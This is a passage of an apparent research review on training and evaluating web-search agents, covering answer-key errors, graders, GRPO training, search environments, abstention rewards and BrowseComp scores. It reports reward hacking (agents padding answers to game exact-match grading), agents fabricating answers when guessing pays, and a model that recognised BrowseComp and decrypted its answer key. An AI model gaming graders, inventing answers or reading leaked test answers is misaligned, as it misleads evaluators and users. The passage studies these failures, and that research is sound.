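Among the drafts that the agent had failed to solve, repair raised the share with a unique answer from 72% to 90%. But the audit covers only drafts that the agent solved after repair, not the 60% that stayed unsolved, where broken questions are probably more common. Repairing shortcuts seems to have made questions slightly less reliable, as expected when a builder loosens clues, although the drop in uniqueness is only two questions out of 50. With groups this small, 94% is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 98%.

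Other teams report similar or somewhat higher error rates. In *REDSearcher*, university-level annotators checked 500 tasks for logical consistency and sufficient evidence, and just over 85% passed. People given 30 minutes to search solved 47% of the tasks, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 model solved about 40%. If nearly 15% of the tasks are flawed, some of those failures are due to the flaws. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 of their questions, and fewer than ten had a clear mismatch between question and answer. That standard is looser, because a question with two good answers could still pass.

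Human checking doesn't remove every error either. *FineVerify* reports 10 faulty questions (5%) in a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions that Chen and colleagues' students had already confirmed. Some were inconsistent and others had more than one valid answer. The true error rate is probably at least 5%, because reviewers looked only at questions that the automatic method had flagged, and two of them had to agree on each case.

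## Grading the answers and training on them

Even when the answer key is right, exact match rejects many correct responses, so many teams use a more lenient grader.

### Exact match, word overlap and a judge

Suppose the answer key is "The Salt Ledger" and an agent responds "The novel is The Salt Ledger by Ines Varga". The response is correct, but three common graders each score it differently.

Exact match gives a correct answer 0 if it is written as a full sentence, because of the extra words. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines a version in which the builder can store several acceptable answers and the response has to match only one of them. This handles alternative titles but not full sentences.

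Word overlap gives it 0.5. The usual measure is F1, which *ZeroSearch* (2025), a paper on training search agents, computes as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

where $IN$ is the number of words the response shares with the key, $PN$ the number of words in the response and $RN$ the number in the key. Here that is $2 \times 3$ divided by $9 + 3$.

A judge model reads the question, the key and the response, and checks whether the response's answer means the same thing as the key. It should give this response a score of 1.

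| Response | Exact match | Word overlap | Reliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Salt Ledger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The novel is The Salt Ledger by Ines Varga | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The Salt Merchant | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The Salt Ledger or The Iron Orchard | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the answer key is right, exact match accepts almost no wrong answers. Word overlap gives credit to wrong answers that resemble the key, and here it scores the wrong novel above the correct answer written as a sentence. It also gives 0.6 to an agent that names two novels without choosing between them.

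Agents learn to exploit gaps in grading. *ZeroSearch* reports that agents trained on exact match began to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match would have given these answers no reward, so the grader was presumably checking whether the response contained the correct answer. The team switched to F1, which lowers the score for every extra word.

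Training with F1 as the reward can also produce better agents than training with exact match. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared three rewards: F1, exact match, and whether the response contains the key. F1 gave the best results, up to 52.6% better than exact match on average. Partial scores probably help because they distinguish between attempts even when none matches the key exactly.

A judge model seems to work better still. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, replaced F1 with a cheap judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The resulting agents did much better on tests graded by a stronger judge. The F1 agents had therefore been trained on a different measure from the one used to test them, but the stronger judge's verdicts are also closer to what a person would say. The two judges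 agreed on 97.62% of answers, although the cheap one costs a fifth as much. *SearchGym* (2026) has the same mismatch, since it uses F1 as the reward and a judge for evaluation.

A judge's reliability depends on the kind of answer it grades. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a judge with a fixed rule on about 70,000 responses to South Korean exam questions with whole-number answers, and the two agreed 99.31% of the time. On questions about statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge agreed with people on only 88.3% of responses. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it was correct but underspecified. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) lists other known faults of judges, such as favouring their own model's writing and giving different verdicts on different runs.

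In training, a wrongly accepted answer probably does more harm than a wrongly rejected one. If the judge rejects a correct answer, the agent doesn't learn from that success, but if the judge regularly accepts a certain kind of bad answer, the agent will learn to produce more answers of that kind.

### Choosing trajectories to imitate

In supervised fine-tuning, the grade decides which recorded trajectories the model will imitate. For WebSailor, Li and colleagues kept a trajectory only if it

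- ended in the correct answer
- was no longer than 32,000 tokens
- contained more than five tool calls.

The team limited the length because the teacher models could handle longer texts than the models in training. They required more than five calls because planning shows mainly in longer searches. Just over 2,000 trajectories were enough for this stage. The two length rules remove the easiest tasks and some of the hardest, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 32,000-token limit may restrict the agent's performance. Many of its later failures occurred because it ran out of context space.

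They also rewrote the teacher's reasoning. The teachers were open reasoning models that think at great length, and over dozens of tool calls their thoughts would fill the available text. The team feared too that a model trained on them would copy their style instead of developing its own way of exploring. So they deleted all the thoughts, kept the actions and results, and had another model write a short new thought for each step:

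$$\hat\tau_t \sim \pi^*(\tau \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the rewriting model, $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ is the record before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the teacher took at that step, and $o_t$ is its result.

Including $o_t$ is questionable because the new thought is supposed to come before the action. Suppose the teacher searched for the founder of the Orsk Film School and found Marta Lind. The rewriting model is given this result when it explains why the search was a good idea, so it may make a lucky search look well-founded. An agent that imitates such thoughts could learn to express more confidence in its next step than the evidence supports.

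It isn't clear that the filter for correct answers matters much at this stage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, had a teacher, gpt-oss-120b, produce more than 97,000 trajectories, of which about 57% ended in the right answer. They then trained the same model on different selections and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Trajectories used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81% |
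| Incorrect only | 55.06% |
| All | 54.46% |

The largest gap is about five questions out of 830, so the three results are effectively the same. The team argues that this is because a failed trajectory still shows how to order searches, open pages and inspect evidence. This is plausible for a capable teacher, whose failures probably consist mostly of sensible steps, but a weaker teacher's failures might be much worse to imitate. The explanation suggests that at this stage the model mainly learns how to search, and that a wrong answer at the end of a long trajectory has little effect.

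### Comparing attempts within a group

Reinforcement learning has no teacher to copy, so it depends on the grade. Most of these teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The agent attempts the same question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

$A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. If it is positive, training makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. This excludes text returned from the web, because the agent didn't write it.

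If one of eight attempts is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875}$, or about 0.331. The correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.125)/0.331$, about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

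A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the question, however many searches it made.

Training also limits how far a single update can change the model. Let $r$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. In the settings Tao and colleagues use for TRACE, each token contributes

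$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a token from a successful attempt has become 28% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update.

If the agent solves a question with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

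$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

About 99% of groups provide a signal when the agent's success rate is 50%, compared with 57% when it is 10% and only 15% when it is 2%. The formula is symmetrical, so a question the agent solves 98% of the time is as unhelpful as one it solves 2% of the time. The best training questions are those of intermediate difficulty for the agent, so the best selection changes as the agent improves.

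This is one reason to fine-tune first. Li and colleagues found that WebSailor was much weaker when they skipped fine-tuning, especially on BrowseComp, where an unprepared agent rarely succeeds. But the step isn't always necessary. Tao and colleagues took a newer model with only four billion parameters and, without fine-tuning, raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2% to 30.0% with ordinary GRPO.

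### Finding questions at the right difficulty

The most direct solution is to measure the difficulty in advance. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent try each question eight times before a stage of training and keeps those it solves one to seven times. Like the earlier checks that require a success, this removes many questions with wrong answer keys, but a sound question that the agent solves 2% of the time also has an 85% chance of being removed.

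They repeat the measurement before the next stage, because the agent has improved by then and some questions have become too easy. Accuracy on GAIA levelled off at 64.7% in the first stage and reached 68.3% in the second, which used harder questions and allowed longer responses.

WebSailor deals with the problem both before and during training. Before training, the team removes only the questions that the agent solves in all eight attempts. During training, WebSailor's algorithm, Duplicating Sampling Policy Optimization (DUPO), drops every group whose attempts all got the same grade and replaces the dropped groups with copies of randomly chosen remaining ones.

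Suppose a batch has 64 questions, each with a 2% success rate. About ten groups will contain a success, so DUPO fills the other 54 places with copies of those ten, and each appears more than six times on average. The copies add no information, but they keep the useless groups from diluting the update and take no time to produce. An earlier method, DAPO, drew new questions until the batch was full, which meant waiting for more searches to finish. Li and colleagues report that DUPO is about two to three times faster. The drawback is less variety, since the agent in this example learns from ten questions instead of 64.

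*WebSailor-V2*, a later paper by the same team, replaces this approach with larger batches and more attempts per question. At a 2% success rate, 16 attempts give a training signal about 28% of the time, nearly twice as often as eight. The paper also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so a single success in eight gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. A lone success then counts 1.75 times as much as one in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under the usual formula, which makes training less sensitive to lucky guesses.

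They leave some failures out of training, such as attempts that reached the length limit without giving an answer. Learning from every failure had made training unstable, and the agent could eventually stop producing correctly formatted output. However, without a penalty for reaching the limit, the agent has less incentive to answer before then.

Another choice is how often to reuse each batch of attempts. Qu and colleagues found that using a batch for several updates raised the reward faster at first, but the reward later declined. Their model scored 68.9% on GAIA when they used each batch once, compared with 66.8% when they reused batches. Wan and colleagues also got better results from fresh attempts.

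After trying many such variations, the WebSailor-V2 team concluded that the data and the stability of the training environment probably matter more than the algorithm. They also trained an agent on BrowseComp's test questions, and it did substantially worse than one trained on their artificial questions. Their explanation is that BrowseComp is small and its human-written questions are inconsistent. Another possible reason is that many BrowseComp questions may have been too hard for any attempt in a group to succeed, which would leave the agent little to learn from.

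### The live web or a stored copy

Reinforcement learning needs many searches. During training, LiteResearcher's agent made 45.8 million searches and opened pages 27.4 million times. Qu and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for this. They paid no fees because they used their own copy of about 32 million web pages. A search took about 0.15 seconds instead of 1.5 to 2, and opening a page took 0.17 seconds instead of 7.9.

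OpenResearcher made the same choice when producing its trajectories, using a collection of about 15 million documents. Its 5.76 million searches would have cost between $5,760 and $28,800. Both papers put their own cost at zero, but this excludes the computers and the work of building the collection.

Repeatability is just as important. Suppose an agent can reliably answer a question, but in one of eight attempts a web page fails to load and the agent answers wrongly. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, so training discourages a good series of searches. If the page had loaded, all eight attempts would have been correct and the group would have had no effect on training. A stored collection avoids most such failures.

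The main difficulty is making the collection realistic, especially ensuring that it contains the necessary evidence. *OpenResearcher* searched the live web once for each question together with its answer, and added about 10,000 of the resulting pages to its collection. Without those pages, the teacher's share of correct attempts fell from 56.9% to 43.8%. It came across a supporting page in only 1.7% of attempts, so it was probably answering from memory or from other pages. A model trained on trajectories from this reduced collection scored 6.35% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 54.81% for one trained on trajectories from the full collection.

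Some of that drop may come from less data, because the team made four attempts per question without the supporting pages and the 54.81% model appears to be the one trained on a larger set. Even so, trajectories that ended in right answers were poor training material when the collection lacked the evidence. In the earlier experiment, where the collection contained the evidence, even trajectories that ended in wrong answers were good training material.

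Qu and colleagues write a question from a page, delete that page from their collection, and add related pages from the live web. The agent then has to find the fact somewhere else, which is closer to ordinary searching than looking for one planted page.

*ZeroSearch* goes further and has a language model simulate the search engine. This needs no collection, but the model can invent results, and Qu and colleagues object that it doesn't reproduce real pages faithfully.

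WebSailor-V2 uses both kinds of environment. The team tests its algorithms on an offline copy of Wikipedia, where experiments are fast and cheap, and does the final training on the live web. Software between the agent and the web saves results, retries failed requests and switches to another source when one stops working. This removes some of the noise while still giving the agent current pages.

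The evidence on which environment trains better agents is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of seven-billion-parameter agents on ten tests, three earlier agents trained on the live web averaged between 57% and 67%, while three trained on stored or simulated material averaged between 19% and 51%. But LiteResearcher's agent, which wasn't trained on the live web, beat a live-web agent of the same size in all eight tests, including by 71.3% to 63.9% on GAIA. The agents in both comparisons also differed in their training questions and methods, so neither shows the effect of the environment alone. The older stored collections were also much narrower, often just Wikipedia. A large and varied copy may be nearly as good as the live web for questions whose answers don't change.

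### Right answers with poor evidence

An agent rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward whether it found good evidence, remembered the answer or guessed. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on science benchmarks, conjectures that this is why models often guess an answer and work backwards to confirm it. In search tasks, proposing a candidate and checking it is a good method, and often the only one, so guessing is a problem only when the agent skips the check.

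MiniMax addresses this with the rule described earlier, that an answer must rest on retrieved evidence. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* explains that the company applies the rule to trajectories from teacher models so that the new model doesn't learn to produce plausible answers without looking anything up.

An evidence requirement should discard few good trajectories. In OpenResearcher's analysis of attempts at BrowseComp-Plus, the agent had opened at least one page marked as evidence in 95% of the correct attempts. When it opened no such page, it was right only 7.9% of the time. But opening the right page doesn't prove that the agent used it, and the requirement's reliability depends on the model that checks it.

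A related problem is that each attempt gets only one grade. If an agent makes ten useful searches and then misreads the last page, GRPO discourages the searches as much as the misreading. It also encourages 20 wasted searches if the agent then succeeds.

TRACE gives credit to single turns, meaning one tool call and its result. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model scores how predictable the answer key has become, much as Qian and colleagues did when they tested questions for shortcuts. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the answer key after $k$ turns. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the credit for the next turn is

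$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2, and then falls to 1. The first and third turns each get $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the second gets nothing. A turn that widens the gap gets negative credit. The credits add up to $\log(4/1)$ regardless of the number of turns, so the agent can't increase its total credit by adding pointless searches.

The benefit of a search often appears only when the agent opens one of the results, so each turn's credit is a weighted average over that turn and the next two. Training combines this credit with the usual advantage for the final answer. Across four tests, this method raised the small model's average score from 29.5% with ordinary GRPO to 34.0%, and a larger model's from 32.5% to 38.1%. These are single training runs, but both models improved on every test.

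Earlier attempts to reward intermediate steps did worse. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) added a reward for retrieving relevant material and found that performance fell as the reward grew. TRACE may work better because it rewards changes in how predictable the answer is, so finding the same fact twice earns nothing extra. But an irrelevant page that happens to mention the answer can also make it more predictable, and a search that rules out a wrong candidate may hardly change the score.

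Other teams also base the reward on how much the agent searches or how quickly it finishes. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a limited bonus for searching more, but multiplies it by the score for the answer, so an agent can't earn it by making lots of calls and then failing. MiniMax rewards finishing quickly, which encourages the agent to run searches in parallel. The best choice presumably depends on whether the agent currently gives up too early or wastes time.

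### Admitting uncertainty

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an agent that says it couldn't find the answer scores the same as one that gives a made-up wrong answer, so guessing can only help. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, argue that this trains search agents to fabricate answers when their searches fail.

Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a small reward of 0.05 for declining to answer. The model, which they had not fine-tuned first, learned to decline 99.9% of the time. This may be because of how the advantage is calculated. If the model declines in one attempt and answers wrongly in seven, the rewards are 0.05 and seven zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so declining gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer would have got in its place. Declining is also much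 easier than finding the answer.

Adding questions with no answer didn't work reliably either. When these made up 30% of the training questions, a model without prior fine-tuning declined to answer more than half the time, while a fine-tuned one almost never did.

Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that the agent can answer it, and start from a reward for declining of

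$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value encourages the agent to keep trying. They treat any $p$ below 0.05 as 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.2$, declining is worth about 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. By this formula, answering pays on average when the chance of success is above about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent declines too often and raises it when it declines too rarely.

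With this reward, a fine-tuned model declined 19% of questions. Of the answers it did give, 66.2% were correct, up from 55.9%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar reliability but lowered that share to 48.8%. The experiments used one small model and fairly short Wikipedia questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on searches with a hundred steps. The agent may also learn which kinds of question it usually fails and decline those without searching properly. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could affect less widely covered subjects most.

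### Explaining the answer

A person who asks which novel fits four clues may want to know how each clue fits, where the evidence came from and which parts remain doubtful. Exact match gives 0 to a response that names the right novel and explains all this, and 1 to the title alone. A judge that compares the answer with the key gives both responses 1, so the explanation neither lowers nor raises the score.

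Some rewards cover part of what a reader needs. Zhang and colleagues have a judge score the agent's citations during training, and MiniMax penalizes mixing languages. For requests that call for a report, MiniMax replaces the answer key with a judge that scores accuracy, openness about sources and reasoning, the handling of uncertainty, and warnings about risks. TRACE is hard to apply to such requests because it measures progress by how predictable a short stored answer is. Tao and colleagues doubt that this measure would remain reliable for a long response, which could take many equally good forms.

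## Measuring what the built tasks added on short-answer tests

Deng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their own tasks to produce an agent, FORT-Searcher. The training raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 20.4 points, from 62.9% to 83.3%. The agent learned by imitating 40,000 successful trajectories from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 84.4%, so perhaps any reasonable set of questions would have worked with that teacher. Testing this requires changing only the questions.

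### Changing only the questions

Deng and colleagues ran this experiment on a smaller scale. They trained the same base model on four sets of 3,000 trajectories, with the same teacher, search tools and training recipe. Three of the sets came from a pool of six open datasets, including InfoSeek, OpenSeeker and REDSearcher, and differed in their average number of retrieval calls. The fourth came from FORT.

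| Questions | Retrieval calls | Round of first appearance | Named before evidence | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| Open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7% |
| Open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9% |

Longer searches made better training material, but most of the benefit came from increasing the calls from 30 to 65. With calls held at 100, FORT's questions added another 3.2 points. The answer also appeared later in FORT's trajectories, which fits the team's view that shortcuts make a question less useful for training.

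The datasets also differ in their subjects and probably in their error rates. Since many open questions take far fewer than 100 calls, the team probably had to pick unusually long attempts to reach that average. Some of those may be long only because the teacher searched unproductively. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it ranks the four datasets without showing how much each one added.

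Then there is chance. If an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of about 60% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points. If the two agents' results were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be 1.9 points, and a gap of 3.2 points or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. Because both agents answered the same questions, the real uncertainty is probably smaller. If one agent was right and the other wrong on fewer than about a third of the questions, the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the team ran BrowseComp only once per agent, and retraining on the same data could also shift the score.

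A second experiment supports the first. Deng and colleagues removed FORT's controls against shortcuts and trained a four-billion-parameter model on the resulting questions. The model scored 61.9% with all six controls, 58.1% without cycles, long-tail entities and derived facts, and 54.9% with none. The 7.0-point drop is unlikely to be chance. But removing the controls also cuts the number of calls by about two thirds, and a change of that size made a 5.0-point difference in the open data. So the controls seem to help mostly by making searches longer, with perhaps two or three points coming from better questions at the same length. A builder can fairly claim credit for both gains, since easy questions don't produce many long, successful searches.

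The gap between finished agents is much larger. REDSearcher's agent scores 57.4%, while a version of FORT-Searcher with the same base model scores 77.2%. That gap of almost 20 points also reflects different teachers, training methods and amounts of data. The 3.2-point gap is a much better guide to what the questions contributed, although it compares FORT with a pool of datasets rather than with REDSearcher alone.

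### Gains in points and gains in percent

Pandit and colleagues also varied only the dataset. For every dataset, they used gpt-oss-20b as the teacher, kept the trajectories that reached the stored answer, and fine-tuned the same models on them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B. FRAMES is a set of multi-hop questions written by people, and TaskCraft and ASearcher are two earlier training sets.

| Training set | Trajectories | Tool calls in each | BrowseComp | FRAMES |
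|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2% | 45.6% |
| ASearcher | 20,000 | 10.9 | 2.4% | 50.3% |
| TaskCraft | 7,700 | 5.4 | 2.8% | 53.1% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 5,500 | 20.4 | 5.2% | 61.1% |

The smallest set gave the best results, so the number of trajectories can't explain its advantage. Longer trajectories might explain part of it, because this comparison didn't hold the number of tool calls constant as the FORT experiment did. But the agent trained on the smallest set didn't run much longer searches itself, making 11.8 distinct tool calls per question on FRAMES, compared with 10.8 after training on TaskCraft and 15.1 after training on ASearcher.

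On BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 5.2%. This is a relative gain of 86%, but only 2.4 points, or about 31 more correct answers out of 1,266. The difference is probably real, but the agent still fails on nearly 95% of the questions.

The abstract of *SAGE* reports a relative gain of up to 23%. That figure comes from FRAMES, where a seven-billion-parameter agent trained on SAGE's questions scored 32.3%, compared with 26.2% for an agent trained on older datasets. Xu and colleagues tested 300 questions, so the difference is about 18 correct answers. The training questions weren't the only difference between the agents. The older agent came ready-made from the Search-R1 team, which had rewarded it for exact matches, while Xu and colleagues used a judge model to reward their own.

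The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, training the same base model on 20,000 MuSiQue questions with the judge as the reward. That agent scored 25.0%, which widens SAGE's advantage slightly, to 7.3 points.

The result depends heavily on the version of the data, which is less reassuring. The agent scored between 28.1% and 29.3% on FRAMES when the question writer had received zero, one or three rounds of feedback. Only the version with two rounds, which is behind the 23% figure, reached 32.3%. The questions from three rounds were the hardest, but training on them gave the lowest FRAMES score of the four. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty alone is not enough. They may be right, but with 300 questions some of the variation is surely noise. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, the SAGE agent scored 2.6% and the MuSiQue agent 2.1%, a difference of one question.

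### The same model with a different score

Without more training, an agent's score can rise by as much as a good training run would add. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an open agent that scores 45.5% on BrowseComp, or 64.6% with a setting called discard-all. Under this setting, when old searches fill the context window (the text a model can process at once), the program deletes the record and the agent starts again from the question.

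Restarting helps because it gives the agent another attempt. Suppose an agent finds the right answer 40% of the time, gives a wrong one 20% of the time, and runs out of context the other 40%. Without restarts it scores 40%. If it can restart up to five times, and its attempts are independent, it scores about 66%. Real gains should be smaller, because a question that exhausts the context once is likely to do so again.

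Other context-management methods summarize old searches instead of deleting them. Steel.dev, a site that collects published BrowseComp scores and notes how each was obtained, lists several models under more than one setup. *LiveBrowseComp* also tests some of the same models without context management.

| Model | One setup | Another setup |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 45.5% (without discard-all) | 64.6% (discard-all) |
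| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% (simple folding of the context) | 78.6% (discard-all) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% (*LiveBrowseComp*'s test program) | 85.9% (Google's own test) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% (one agent) | 92.2% (four agents) |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% (no context management) | 91.2% (summarized context) |

The difference is small for Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window and a score with little room to rise. For the other open models in the table, the difference is several times larger than the 3.2-point gap between FORT's questions and the open ones.

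Deng and colleagues handled this well by testing their agents with and without context management. Training added between 17.8 and 21.2 points on BrowseComp, depending on the model's size, when both the base model and the trained agent used context management, and between 5.3 and 18.9 points when neither did. The measured gain from training therefore depends on the test setup, even when the setup is the same before and after training.

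Scores also depend on the base model. Three successive Alibaba models of about the same size scored 77.2%, 79.8% and 83.3% after training on FORT's data. Xie and colleagues' recipe scored 37.0% on an older base model and 45.5% on the newer one. If a team fine-tunes this year's model and compares it with last year's agent, as much of the gain may come from Alibaba's newer base model as from the team's own work.

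Some scores come from only part of the test. Xie and colleagues report QUEST's main BrowseComp result on all 1,266 questions, but used 130 of them to study what each training stage contributed. A score near 50% on 130 questions has a margin of error of almost 9 points, compared with less than 3 on the full set. A small sample may also be easier or harder than the whole, so its scores don't belong in the same ranking as full results.

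Finally, an agent may find the test's answers online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers leaking through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some cases the model recognized the test and decrypted the test's answers. Pandit and colleagues and Deng and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many datasets, but no list of blocked sites can cover every copy.

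### Taking away remembered facts

Even without leaks, a model may be able to answer a BrowseComp question from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) was an attempt to prevent this. Its creators were researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

They took recent events from six constantly updated databases, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They removed well-known events and facts that might soon change, such as a film's total earnings. Before writing questions, each writer had to attempt ten from BrowseComp, spend at least two hours on any question before giving up, and solve at least two of the ten. One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then asks for the year of a similar flaw, rated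 0.7 points more severe, in an email marketing tool.

Reviewers followed the evidence for each answer and checked rival answers proposed by several language models. They also tried to replace every recent page with an older one. If they could, the question didn't depend on recent facts and they removed it. The final set has 335 questions.

To compare the difficulty of the two tests, the team gave questions from both to a new group of people, who could use only web search and again had to spend at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about the same time on both sets.

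The models did much worse on the new questions. Without search tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With search, the 11 models averaged 64.4% on BrowseComp and 35.9% on LiveBrowseComp. The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops for individual models range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the new questions, at 43.2%.

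The match in human difficulty is a good reason to think that memory explains much of the drop. But the drop doesn't closely follow how much each model remembered. For six of the models, the team also measured how many of the 830 student-confirmed questions in BrowseComp-Plus each could answer without tools at least once in four tries.

| Model | From memory | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
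| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax M2.5 remembered more than twice as many answers as Kimi K2.5, but its score fell by only 2.3 points more. One possible reason is that memory also helps when a model can't name the answer, for example by suggesting candidates to look up. Another is that search tools may cover recent, obscure pages poorly, which would lower every model's score. People also used web search, but not necessarily with the same tools.

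The team also removed every document supporting the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the six models search what was left. The models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly on average, down from 26.1% with no search. The researchers take this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. But an agent that did only that would presumably have kept its remembered answer. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were wrong, and the agents may have trusted them over correct answers they remembered.

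The search queries are a better sign of reliance on memory. For each of the four models studied, more than half of the queries were based on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. Proposing candidates isn't a fault, but a model with more knowledge will propose better ones.

This weakens raw scores more than matched comparisons as evidence of the value of built tasks. In the FORT experiment, all four agents started from the same base model, so memory can't easily explain why one set of questions worked better than another. Nobody has shown how much of that advantage would remain on LiveBrowseComp, where none of the 11 models was tested both before and after training on built tasks.

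### Scores near the ceiling

By September 2026, the best single agents scored above 90% on BrowseComp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The revised FORT paper lists Kimi K3, an open model, at 91.2%. Several agents working together score slightly higher, and the highest score Steel.dev mentions is 93.3%, for Claude Mythos 5.

At this level the test can hardly rank the best models. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested several of them with different search providers in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes several of the leading models' scores.

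Faulty questions further lower the highest score an agent can reach by finding the true answers. The *FineVerify* reviewers found that 5% of a sample of confirmed BrowseComp questions were faulty. If that rate holds for the whole test, an agent that always found the true answer would score about 95%, unless it sometimes matched a faulty key by luck. GPT-6 Astra would need about 44 more correct answers to reach that score. An agent that scored much higher than 95% might have found leaked answers.

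BrowseComp is still useful for comparing training sets on smaller models, especially in matched experiments where scores are around 60%. It is less useful once a student model scores nearly as high as its teacher. FORT-Searcher is 1.1 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so imitating that teacher on better questions may not raise its score much further. LiveBrowseComp leaves more room for improvement, but later models will also learn its recent facts in training, so its builders will have to keep writing new questions.

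## How requests from real users differ, and how their answers are scored

BrowseComp's writers started with an answer and wrote a question to fit it, and the programs that build training questions do the same. Real users usually don't know the answer, and often they aren't looking for a single fact.

### What people ask

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected requests through a public website for seven weeks in spring 2025. A visitor typed a request, two anonymous models with web search answered it, and the visitor could vote for the better response. The team released 24,069 conversations with 11,650 people in 136 countries.

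A model sorted the requests by purpose. Only 19.3% were factual lookups, such as who invented lambda calculus. The rest included summaries, analyses, recommendations, explanations, practical instructions and creative writing. Among the English requests, the most common topics were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%). The requests came from users of a site for comparing chatbots, which probably explains some of the interest in technology. The models on the site answer fairly quickly, so users may have asked for less than they would from an agent that works for half an hour.

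Miroyan and colleagues also had a model check samples of 100 requests and 100 BrowseComp questions for various properties:

| Property | Search Arena | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Reads like a deductive puzzle | 3% | 80% |
| Sets explicit limits of time or place | 25% | 99% |
| Needs several detailed clues combined | 36% | 92% |
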